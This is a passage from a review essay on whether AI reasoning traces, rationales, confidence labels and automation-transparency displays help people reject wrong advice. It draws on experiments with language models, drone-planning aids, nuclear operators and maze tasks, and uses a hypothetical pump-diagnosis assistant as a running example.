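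The result may not apply to reasoning traces, because nobody in the experiment saw one. For the extensive version, the researchers had a language model rewrite Gemini's trace as three reasons supporting the final decision, in the first person and as if the writer were still working it out. For the brief version, they asked for a single paragraph with a clear decision and ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". Both instructions would remove the doubts and contradictions that might have warned a reader.

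In the example that Chen and colleagues print, the ten past decisions include two candidates with identical ratings for education and experience, one hired and one rejected. Something other than those ratings must have mattered. The displayed reasoning cites several past candidates in favour of rejecting the new one but doesn't mention this pair. The results therefore apply best to one-sided rationales written to look like a reasoning trace. They may also apply to the summaries in commercial products, which the researchers wanted to imitate, if those summaries are equally one-sided.

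### Raw traces, summaries and arguments for both sides

Palod and colleagues showed people an unedited reasoning trace. They recruited high-school graduates through the research platform Prolific and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants had studied these subjects but mostly couldn't solve problems this difficult. For each problem, they saw R1's answer, which was wrong half the time, and judged whether it was correct. They could earn 25 cents for each correct judgment.

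The wrong answers were R1's own mistakes, and the traces were the ones that had led to them. There were five groups of 25. The first saw only the answer, and the second also saw R1's full trace. The third saw a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini in fewer than 250 words. The fourth saw a one-sided rationale and the fifth a dual explanation, both written by a different model, DeepSeek V3.

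| Display | H | F | d' | c | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| With full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
| With summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| With one-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| With dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

As before, H is the share of right answers that people accepted, F is the share of wrong answers they accepted, and d' and c are calculated from H and F.

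In Palod and colleagues' study, showing the trace raised acceptance of right answers (H) by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers (F) unchanged, so it improved discrimination about as much as the dual explanation did. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided rationales persuade without informing, and that only the dual explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. A display that only persuades would raise both H and F.

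Two of their other claims also conflict with their results. They write that traces and rationales significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but false trust was lower with every kind of explanation. They attribute the high false trust in the answer-only group to participants' limited knowledge, but they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups' knowledge should have been just as limited. They also write that people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones only with the dual explanation, but people who saw the summary did both too.

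These results don't establish that traces protect people from wrong advice. Each rate in the table comes from only about 100 judgments, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. If we treat the judgments as independent, the 95% interval for the trace's effect is about 2 to 28 points on H and about −14 to 14 points on F. The interval for F is wide enough to include both a real benefit and serious harm. The 7.3-point fall in F with the dual explanation is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The intervals for the gains in d' include zero for both displays. Because each person made eight judgments, the true uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals suggest.

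After judging each answer, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached the answer. They found the one-sided rationale helpful 83.0% of the time, the dual explanation 72.4%, the summary 64.0% and the trace 56.5%. Yet the model that wrote the one-sided rationale had taken no part in solving the problem, so its text couldn't describe how R1 had solved it.

Palod and colleagues also published enough detail to reconstruct how often people accepted answers after reading something they found helpful or unhelpful.

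| What people read | Judgments | H | F | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, found helpful | 113 | 89% | 84% | 0.20 |
| Trace, found unhelpful | 87 | 53% | 22% | 0.82 |
| Summary, found helpful | 128 | 83% | 71% | 0.41 |
| Summary, found unhelpful | 72 | 32% | 18% | 0.44 |

People who found a trace helpful accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. The trace group distinguished right answers from wrong ones mostly when they found the trace unhelpful. People who found the summaries unhelpful were more suspicious of all the answers, but no better at telling which were wrong.

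One possible reason is that R1's difficulties, such as the question about the shortcut in the integral, sometimes appeared in the raw trace but not in the summary. Another is that people may have rated the reasoning as unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong, since they were asked about the reasoning only after judging the answer. The groups are too small to show which reason is right, and the difference between the two values of d' for the trace could be due to chance. Still, a supplier that picks the display its users rate as most helpful could easily pick the one that leads them to accept the most wrong advice.

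The dual explanation seems mainly to have made people more cautious than the one-sided rationale did, as it also did in Si and colleagues' experiment. People accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and c rose from −0.42 to −0.19 while d' rose only from 0.44 to 0.54.

The integral example suggests why dual explanations don't help more. R1's answer was right, so DeepSeek V3 had no real error to report and instead listed slips that someone might make, such as forgetting to divide by two or getting a sign wrong. Readers who can do the integral know that R1 made none of these slips, but other readers have to judge whether the warnings sound serious, as with the two texts about Joe Torre's place in the baseball rankings.

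Palod and colleagues also separated the judgments by how familiar people were with the problem. They recommend the dual explanation for people who doubt that they can solve it. People who thought they might solve it with more time were most accurate with the dual explanation, at 64.0%, compared with 61.7% with the trace and 51.8% with the summary. But people who couldn't solve the problem at all were slightly more accurate with the trace than with the dual explanation, at 58.9% compared with 56.7%, and had a lower rate of false trust. These groups are smaller again, so the differences don't justify giving novices one display and experts another.

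### Flawed steps and confident wording

If raw traces help at all, they presumably do so because readers notice something wrong in them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how often readers do this by planting flaws in the reasoning and asking 800 people to find them. Each person saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict.

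GPT-4V wrote the reasoning, and the researchers either left it unchanged or introduced one type of flaw: an omission, which removed a necessary step; a contradiction, which made the text conflict with itself; or a hallucination, defined here as an invented detail found in neither the picture nor the description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 their agreement with the verdict and their willingness to trust the system with similar judgments.

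| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| With an omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| With a hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most of the contradictions and invented details, but fewer than half of the omissions. To notice an omission, the reader has to know what should be there. An operator who has never thought of the upstream valve won't notice that the assistant hasn't considered it. When the researchers gave the same task to AI models, the models also missed omissions far more often than the other flaws. Omissions were the most common flaw in the unedited reasoning of the six models that Park and colleagues examined.

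Some people who noticed a gap may have answered no because they didn't consider a missing step a factual or logical error. But the figures are probably too high for ordinary use, where nobody asks an operator whether the reasoning on the screen contains an error.

Park and colleagues conclude that users often equate trust with agreeing with the outcome, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82), and people who reported an error tended to agree and trust less. But these correlations don't show which came first. People may overlook flaws in reasoning when they like its conclusion, or finding a flaw may change their minds about the conclusion. The second must have happened to some extent, because the researchers assigned the flaws and agreement fell when the text contained a contradiction or invented detail.

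They also varied the tone by adding either tentative words such as "might" and "seems" or confident ones such as "definitely" and "clear". Confident wording lowered the odds that people would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. If 66% of people would report a flaw under neutral wording, about 54% would report it under confident wording. The estimate averages over clean and flawed texts, so the confident tone may have made people less able to find flaws or just less willing to report any. Confident wording had no detectable effect on agreement or trust.

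Explicit statements of confidence or hesitation changed how often people accepted a model's answers in *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Its 68 participants each checked six factual claims with the help of a language model that gave an answer and step-by-step reasoning. In a third of the trials, the reasoning ended with a confident sentence, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question." In another third it ended with a hesitant sentence, and in the rest with neither. People accepted 96% of the answers after the confident sentence, 91% after neither and 84% after the hesitant one.

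The researchers attached these sentences to sound and flawed reasoning equally often, so they contained no information about quality, but people still treated them as informative. Many participants asked for statements of uncertainty, and a sentence like this could help if the model made more mistakes when it expressed doubt. Without evidence of that, it is another way to raise or lower acceptance of all advice, whether right or wrong.

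Sun and colleagues found that adding flaws to a model's reasoning, while keeping its answer the same, lowered acceptance from 94% to 86%. In the example they print, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast. The flawed version first places the city in California, then puts it on the Atlantic and reaches the same conclusion. Anyone who rejected the answer because of the flawed reasoning would have been wrong, like the chocolate inspectors misled by a misplaced red box. The study therefore shows that people react to bad reasoning, but not that they become less likely to accept wrong advice.

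Sun and colleagues also varied when the reasoning appeared. Acceptance was 89% when it appeared with the answer, 95% when it appeared after a short delay, and 88% when participants had to click a button to see it. These differences were not significant, but with only about 23 people in each group and acceptance already so high, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. The researchers state in their discussion that incorrect reasoning reduced trust more than showing none, but the experiment had no condition without reasoning.

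The format of the reasoning may matter more than its timing. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people texts generated by GPT-5 in six formats, including a bare answer, a plain sequence of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a problem broken into smaller ones. The researchers inserted one error into some of the texts, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and asked people to find it.

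Participants preferred the formats with plans and subproblems, but they detected and located errors better with a plain sequence of steps. With the formats they preferred, they also wrongly flagged correct reasoning more often, and they reported high trust and little willingness to check. Lim and colleagues suggest that structure can make reasoning look easier to inspect than it is.

Their texts averaged fewer than four steps, though, and a raw trace can run to several pages. An error that stands out in four steps may be much harder to find in a long trace full of abandoned attempts. The model might correct a false statement later in the trace, so an operator would have to read to the end to find out whether it did.

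## Evidence from vehicle and plant operators on displays that show the automation's reasons

Operators of vehicles and industrial plants used automated aids long before language models existed, and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have run experiments on showing an aid's reasons. Under the design principle they call automation transparency, a display should let the operator see the automation's goals, reasons and projected outcomes. Their results are often better than those for classifiers and language models. In several experiments, people with a more transparent display accepted more right advice and rejected more wrong advice. More recent experiments have found only the increase in accepting right advice.

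### Three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments use a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed for the US Army in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. Situation awareness means perceiving the important elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together and predicting what will happen next. The model sorts the information that an operator needs about an automated aid into three levels that match these steps.

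The table gives examples from a task in which people plan missions for uninhabited vehicles, such as drones and crewless boats. The last column applies the same levels to the pump assistant.

| Level | What the display shows | Vehicle planning | Pump assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals and proposed action | "A1 sector search on friendly boat" | "Switch to the standby pump and clean the strainer" |
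| 2 | Reasons and constraints | The speed, coverage and capabilities behind the choice of vehicle | The pressure drop across the strainer and the position of the upstream valve |
| 3 | Projected outcome and uncertainty | "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" | "Flow should recover in two minutes. The valve reading is an hour old" |

Experimenters usually add the levels cumulatively. Chen, Procci and colleagues don't think an operator always needs all three, and suggest that the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough when time is short. They don't expect transparency to raise trust, because a display that shows that an aid is unreliable ought to lower it. They want operators to accept accurate advice and override inaccurate advice. But the model only classifies information, so a designer could fill all three levels of the pump display and still leave out the one reading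 that distinguishes a clogged strainer from a half-closed valve.

### Choosing between two plans

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed uninhabited vehicles with the help of a software agent. For each mission, the agent recommended one plan and offered one alternative. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the recommended plan was wrong in three of the eight missions at each level.

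*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes three displays. The first showed only the plan. The second added the agent's reasons, in a text box and as a wheel whose wedges varied in size and colour with each factor. The third added uncertainty, using a line of text and see-through versions of the wedges and vehicle icons. People accepted about 76% of correct recommendations with the plan alone, 87% with reasons, and 89% with reasons and uncertainty, so most of the gain came from the reasons.

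Mercado and colleagues report that overall performance improved with transparency, while workload and response time did not increase. The agent made errors when its analysis left out relevant information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Participants received intelligence messages before each mission, so they could have information that the agent lacked, like an operator who knows that a fitter has worked on the valve. In the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, displayed reasoning made people give less weight to a fact that the AI lacked. Mercado and colleagues' display may have avoided this because it listed the factors in the agent's analysis, which could make a missing one easier to notice, whereas the hiring display presented arguments for a decision. The tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

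A larger experiment, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), shows more precisely what improved. In it, 131 students judged 200 missions each. An aid called the Recommender proposed one of two vehicles and was right 75% of the time. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. The weights of these measures differed in each mission, and conditions such as rain could raise or lower a vehicle's scores. A map showed the two routes, with a symbol and a number for each condition along them.

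The low-transparency display added a table of the three measures, with larger rows for the measures the Recommender weighted more heavily. The high-transparency display also marked which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each measure. It included a bar graph of how the Recommender had calculated the scores, showing every condition it had used. If the Recommender had left out rain on a route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph. If it had miscalculated the effect of the rain, the graph showed the wrong number.

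For one in ten of the correct recommendations, the graph contained a mistake too small to change the answer, so participants couldn't succeed by rejecting the advice whenever they spotted a mistake. Some of the chocolate inspectors seem to have done that after finding nothing in the red box.

Half the participants also saw whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. All participants used both levels of transparency. H and F are again the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice.

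| Display | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 85% | 28% | 1.79 | −0.23 |
| High transparency | 91% | 27% | 2.18 | −0.40 |
| Low transparency, with confidence | 87% | 28% | 1.83 | −0.27 |
| High transparency, with confidence | 91% | 27% | 2.13 | −0.39 |

Transparency raised acceptance of right advice and left acceptance of wrong advice almost unchanged. Participants became better at telling right advice from wrong (d' rose, p < .001), but they also became more inclined to agree with the Recommender overall (a shift in c), and they still accepted more than a quarter of its wrong recommendations. The spread of the published scores suggests that transparency is unlikely to have changed the rate of accepting wrong advice (F) by more than about six points. A supplier could therefore accurately advertise that such a display improves discrimination, even to a plant that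 worried only about wrong advice and would have gained little from it.

The graph may have had this uneven effect because it made correct advice quicker to confirm. To check a recommendation, participants with low transparency had to work out both vehicles' scores, which the high-transparency display already showed. Correct decisions took 10.7 seconds on average with high transparency and 11.7 with low. But participants still had to check the map to notice that the graph had left out the rain, and people are poor at noticing omissions, as Park and colleagues found when they removed steps from a model's reasoning. This explanation is a guess, because Tatasciore and colleagues didn't record where people looked.

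In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, participants chose the better vehicle about 83% of the time, more often than the Recommender did. The rates in the table imply that, with its advice, they chose correctly about 82% to 83% of the time at low transparency and about 87% at high transparency. Some of the improvement could be learning, because the practice missions came first. Still, the result fits Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's finding that combining people with AI tends to improve performance when the people alone are better than the AI.

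### Confidence labels that were accurate but didn't help

Overall, people who saw confidence labels in this experiment did no better than people who didn't, although the labels were accurate and could have helped them decide which advice to check. The Recommender's advice was right 60% of the time when labeled somewhat confident and 90% of the time when labeled highly confident, and participants learned these figures in training.

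People accepted 91% of right advice labelled high confidence and 87% of right advice labelled lower confidence. For wrong advice, the rates were 36% and 26%. People also took longer over the lower-confidence recommendations. But d', which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, was about the same for both labels (1.80 and 1.87), so the labels changed how readily people accepted advice without helping them judge it.

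Participants who saw labels were hardly more suspicious of the less confident recommendations than those who saw no labels, who accepted about 27% or 28% of wrong advice. The larger difference was that they were more willing to accept confident recommendations that were wrong. There were only five of these in every 100 missions, so they had little effect on the overall rate. In a plant, confident wrong diagnoses might be just as rare, and operators would be least likely to question them.

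Tatasciore and colleagues found no sign that transparency helped most when the advice was doubtful. They had hoped that a less confident label would prompt people to study the graph. They also describe an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on aircraft icing, in which pilots who saw the automation's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many of the pilots who saw the current confidence reported always disagreeing with low-confidence advice, which meant rejecting some that was right.

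### What happens when the aid is usually right

Operators have less reason to check an aid that rarely fails. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested whether transparency would keep them checking. The study gave 193 participants 120 missions in a similar task, with a Recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable. Participants knew roughly how reliable it was but not the exact figure.

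Both displays in this experiment showed reasons. The medium display gave each vehicle's final score, and the high display added the conditions and numbers that produced it. Participants chose a vehicle and said whether the Recommender's information was accurate. A decision counted as a hit only if they accepted correct advice and judged the information correctly.

On this strict definition, hits rose from 88% with the medium display to 94% with the high one. Most of the improvement was in the groups with the less reliable aid, where people using the medium display had missed more of the right advice. Part of the rise may reflect better judgments of the information rather than greater acceptance of the advice, so the figures aren't directly comparable with H in the other experiments. The high display also cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds.

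Participants did not get better at rejecting wrong advice. With the 90% reliable aid, they accepted about 33% of it when they saw the medium display and 35% when they saw the high one. With the 65% reliable aid and the high display, they accepted 24%. So even with the display that explained the calculation most fully, people seem to have accepted more wrong advice when the aid was more reliable.

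That last comparison is weakly supported. Gegoff and colleagues planned it in advance and found it significant (p = .02), but the broader test of whether reliability changed the effect of transparency was not significant (p = .12). The reliable aid also gave inaccurate information on only 12 missions, so each participant saw at most 12 wrong recommendations from it. The direction of the result fits theories of monitoring, which predict that people look less at information when they expect to learn less from it. But Gegoff and colleagues can't tell whether participants didn't look at the graph or looked but didn't understand it.

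A more reliable aid would still be safer overall. If every mission with inaccurate information had produced wrong advice, those acceptance rates would mean about 35 accepted errors per 1,000 missions with the more reliable aid and 84 with the less reliable one. But if a plant buys a more reliable aid, its operators may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

This was also a favourable setting for catching errors, because participants had to judge the information on every mission and received feedback each time. An operator who only clicks to accept or dismiss a diagnosis doesn't have to judge the information and gets no feedback.

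### Studies that found no benefit, or more agreement

Some experiments have been less encouraging. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in two of their group's earlier studies, people also became better at telling right advice from wrong but leaned more toward agreeing, and that the benefit came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others in which more transparency made people reject less of the wrong advice and become worse at telling it from right advice. Many of the language-model rationales had a similar effect, so presenting an aid's reasons graphically isn't enough to make them safe.

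Extra detail can also add little benefit or worsen performance. Bhaskara reviews experiments by Wright and colleagues in which an agent recommended changes to a convoy's route. Adding a reason, such as dense fog in the area, made decisions only marginally more accurate. Another version added the age of the report, for example one hour, as further reasoning. This seemed to create ambiguity, since an operator could wonder whether the fog was still there. Bhaskara counts this among the experiments in which additional information worsened performance on some measure.

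A careful operator should arguably know how old a report is, but the display may have caused trouble by raising a doubt and giving no way to settle it. In the pump example, "the valve reading is an hour old" is useful if someone can go and look at the valve. Otherwise the operator has to guess how much an hour matters.

Situation awareness doesn't reliably improve either. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, reviewed by Bhaskara, people monitoring a robotic squad member understood the situation better when the display showed its reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when the display also showed uncertainty. *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction*, a 2015 study of people supervising a robot in simulated city streets, found that trust was better calibrated without excess workload, but situation awareness didn't improve.

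### Three experiments in nuclear control rooms

Students choosing between drones are very different from a control-room crew. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed nuclear operators.

In the first two experiments, researchers made the automation of individual components more visible. They marked automatic activity next to the components on the plant displays, provided detailed displays for controllers and programs, and added spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing. Operators responded faster to plant upsets, detected more deviations, completed more of their goals and found the task less complex. Situation awareness did not improve in the first experiment, where the messages covered only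 the automation's behaviour. It improved in the second when the messages also covered which equipment had failed and why, although the operators rated their own awareness.

In the third experiment, an automated agent started up the whole plant from cold while operators watched and intervened if something interrupted the process. In the transparent condition, extra displays showed the current step, any alerts, the actions still to come and a history of past activity. Operators with these displays achieved their goals no better than those who had to work out the agent's progress from the plant readings, and they detected fewer process deviations and verified less system information.

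Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators had trouble watching the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. If so, an assistant's reasons could do harm even when they are correct, because an operator reading a diagnosis of the pump in a separate window isn't checking the gauges for an overheating bearing. But the third experiment also used a different kind of automation and a different task from the first two, so the location of the displays may not explain the difference in results.

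None of the three experiments measured H or F, because the automation acted by itself and operators did not accept or reject its advice. The experiments are instead evidence about errors of omission. Component-level transparency seems to have helped operators notice what was happening in the plant, whereas the explanations in most other experiments were meant to help people judge a proposal.

### What the systematic review can support

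Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed experiments published from 2000 to 5 January 2021. Of the 1,714 articles they initially found, 17 met their criteria. Nine of the 17 came from the military and one from nuclear power. In six of the 17, participants responded to proposals, which is the situation closest to the pump assistant's.

Three of those six studies found that transparency increased both correct acceptances and correct rejections, and another found no effect on accuracy. None found a change in workload. In one study, airline pilots assessed recommended diversions for aircraft that couldn't land as planned, and transparency led them to verify the proposed plans less. This could be efficient if the display had already given them the information they needed, or careless if it had only seemed to.

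The reviewers conclude that transparency is promising when people respond to proposals or supervise automation, but that the evidence is unclear for people who only monitor it. They did not pool the results into an average effect because several studies reported too few statistics. Counting how many studies found an improvement doesn't show how large it was, and a small study may have found none only because it had too few participants.

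Twelve of the 17 studies used people who were not experts in the task, often students. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The review also excluded technical reports and other work that was not peer-reviewed. The review states that no study reported a decline in decision accuracy, yet its references include the 2021 experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe as finding poorer discrimination. The two accounts may concern different levels of transparency, or overall accuracy may not have fallen because people accepted more of the right advice.

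### Why the results may not carry over to language-model text

None of the experiments above gave operators advice from a language model, so they can't show how plant, ship, air traffic or maintenance staff would treat right and wrong advice from one, with and without its reasons. The closest evidence is the experiment with radiologists, in which step-by-step explanations did not help them reject more of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. There are several reasons to doubt that a written explanation would work as well as the vehicle displays did.

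In the vehicle task, participants could check the reasons against other information on the same screen. If the graph left out the rain, the map still showed it, with the number the Recommender should have used. But an explanation such as "the strainer has probably clogged, because inlet pressure fell before the flow did" combines readings the operator can check with an inference the operator may not be able to check, and even the readings may be on another display.

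The researchers also designed the Recommender's advice and its graph together, so an error in the advice also showed in the graph. An error may not show in a rationale, because a rationale can omit whatever decided the answer, such as the previous shift's note.

Participants chose between only two vehicles, so anyone who rejected the wrong one picked the right one. A pump has more than two possible faults, so an operator who rejects wrong advice could still pick another wrong fault. The same improvement in rejecting wrong advice would therefore help less in the control room.

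Training may matter as much as the display. Tatasciore and colleagues' participants spent 20 minutes learning to do the task by hand and practised it 20 times before they saw any advice. Gegoff and colleagues also told their participants that the Recommender's mistakes came from overlooking conditions or misjudging their effects. In both experiments, participants got feedback after every mission. Most people who read chatbot rationales in the earlier experiments had no such preparation, and plant operators seldom get feedback so quickly. But licensed operators know their plant far better than students know a drone simulation, and might catch errors that no display would reveal to a novice.

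Format could make a difference too. Gegoff and colleagues think their display saved time because it used icons and graphs, where other studies had mostly used text. One study in van de Merwe and colleagues' review found that transparency increased workload and attributed this to the extra reading. A language model could present its reasons graphically instead of in a paragraph, for example by marking the readings it cites for its diagnosis on the plant diagram. The operator would have less to read and would see at once if the upstream valve had no mark. The marks wouldn't show whether those readings had determined the diagnosis.

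## How to tell whether the operator can check an explanation

The red boxes in the chocolate factory and the graphs in the vehicle experiments helped people decide better, while highlighted words in beer reviews and most written rationales mainly made people agree with the advice more. The best explanation for the difference is how much time and effort a person needs to check the advice against something independent of it. The red boxes greatly reduced that effort. A highlighted phrase in a beer review saves almost none, because a person has to read the review to know whether the highlight is fair, and by then they can judge the review themselves.

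On this account, an explanation helps if it makes checking the advice easier than working out the answer alone, and the operator has the knowledge, time and motive to check.

### An explanation as something to verify

After working on Bansal and colleagues' experiments, Fok and Weld (2023) argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets people verify the answer. For a single decision, they argued, it matters much less whether the explanation shows how the model got there. Their main example is a maze. If an AI claims only that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, a person has to solve the maze to check the claim. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. A proposed solution is also quick to check in the large class of problems that computer scientists call NP-complete, though finding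 one probably takes exponentially long.

When the operator can easily check the advice, even an AI that is usually wrong is useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy, advised by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right and otherwise relies on their own judgment, their accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

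Fok and Weld also sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. In the five where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. In the remaining three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, the gain also appeared when people saw only the prediction and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The five successes also came from mazes and question answering, tasks that may suit cooperation with an AI for other reasons.

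Many checks can show that advice is right or that it is wrong, but not both. Finding that a proposed path through a maze crosses a wall shows that the path is wrong, but not that the maze has no exit. The graph in Tatasciore and colleagues' vehicle experiment may have had a similar limit, since only the rate of accepting correct advice rose.

Diagnosis is harder still to check, because it requires comparing several possible answers. Fok and Weld describe a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. They predict that drawing the shortest path to the recommended exit would not help, because it gives no information about the other two, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. They did not test this, and the viewer would still have to trust that each path was the shortest. But a text that explains only why the strainer might have clogged likewise gives the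 operator no information about other possible causes.

Whether someone can verify an answer also depends on who they are. Fok and Weld borrow conditions from research on how one member of a group convinces the others that an answer is correct. The members need a shared vocabulary and enough information. Those who couldn't solve the problem must know enough to recognise a solution, and the one who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. An experienced operator might therefore be able to use a list of readings to check an answer when a trainee could not. Similarly, a rationale about a mole may affect a physician and a lay person differently.

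### What happened when researchers changed the cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the account directly in five studies with 731 online participants. Participants had to find which one of a maze's four possible exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In pilot studies, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time.

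Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written as directions ("left, left, up, right..."). When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the hard ones 50 by 50. Participants got feedback during training but not afterwards.

The table shows how much more often people accepted wrong suggestions in the condition named first in each row. The figures are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points.

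| Mazes | Comparison | Difference in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Suggestion only, against highlighted path | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium | Suggestion only, against highlighted path | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard | Suggestion only, against highlighted path | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Medium | Written directions, against highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Hard | Written directions, against highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
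| Hard | Bonus of 1 cent per correct maze, against 50 cents | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

If the scale is log-odds, as it appears to be, the odds of accepting a wrong exit in a hard maze were nearly six times as high without the highlighted path. The path made no clear difference in easy mazes, which people could solve at a glance, or in medium ones. The path also raised overall accuracy in hard mazes, so people had not just become more suspicious of the AI.

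Written directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace them through the maze word by word. The directions did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty, compared with the suggestion alone. A language model's rationale usually resembles these directions more than the highlighted path.

In a further exploratory study, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the AI's mistakes as obvious as they could by showing the rest of the path in blue once it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this display was fooled by a wrong suggestion. The sample was small, though, and the display was unrealistic because software that can turn the path blue at the wall has already detected the error and could withhold the suggestion. A plant assistant can't check a whole diagnosis this way, although ordinary software could compare each reading the assistant cites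 with the instrument.

People were also willing to pay for explanations that were easy to check. In the last study, 76 participants chose repeatedly between a full reward without an explanation and a smaller reward with one. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 (just under two cents) for the highlighted path than for the written directions. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos said that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that are substantially less work to check than the task is to do.

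Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. A simple way to write this is that checking pays when

V < (1 − p) × q × W

V is the cost of verifying the advice, p is the share of advice that is right, q is the chance that a check exposes wrong advice, and W is the cost of accepting wrong advice. With p at 80%, even a check that always exposed wrong advice was worth at most 10 cents per maze at the higher bonus and 0.2 cents at the lower one. At the studies' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, those amounts would pay for about 30 seconds and half a second of checking, respectively.

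Gegoff and colleagues found hints that people catch a smaller share of a reliable aid's errors, and the same formula may explain why. Checking is worth 0.35 × q × W when the aid is right 65% of the time, but only 0.10 × q × W when it is right 90% of the time. In a plant, W may be so large that the owner would want every piece of advice checked, but the operator has to do the checking and will usually find that the advice was right.

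An easy check doesn't help if the operator has no motive to make it. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study, for example, opened none of the source links.

The mazes were also an ideal case because the highlighted path was complete, every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake, and anyone can recognise a wall. The experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance under these conditions, but not how often explanations in medicine or plant operation meet them.

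### What persuades people who don't check

When checking takes too much effort, people have to judge the advice by its appearance, including its length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. Most participants lacked the knowledge to answer the questions themselves. In the experiment on length, 179 people saw long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words) or only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

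Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in a bare statement, and most confident with a long explanation. But the longer text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is guessing. It was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

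On the same measure, the models' internal probabilities reached 75% to 78%, so they contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the trials in which the explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence. On those trials, people were better at judging whether the models' answers were correct. Their own final answers were no more accurate, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no better one to replace it.

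An explanation may also persuade people simply by being there. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took this idea from a well-known experiment at a library copying machine. When someone with a few pages to copy asked to jump the queue, 60% of people agreed if they were given no reason, 94% if they were given a real one (being in a rush) and 93% if they were given an empty one (having to make copies).

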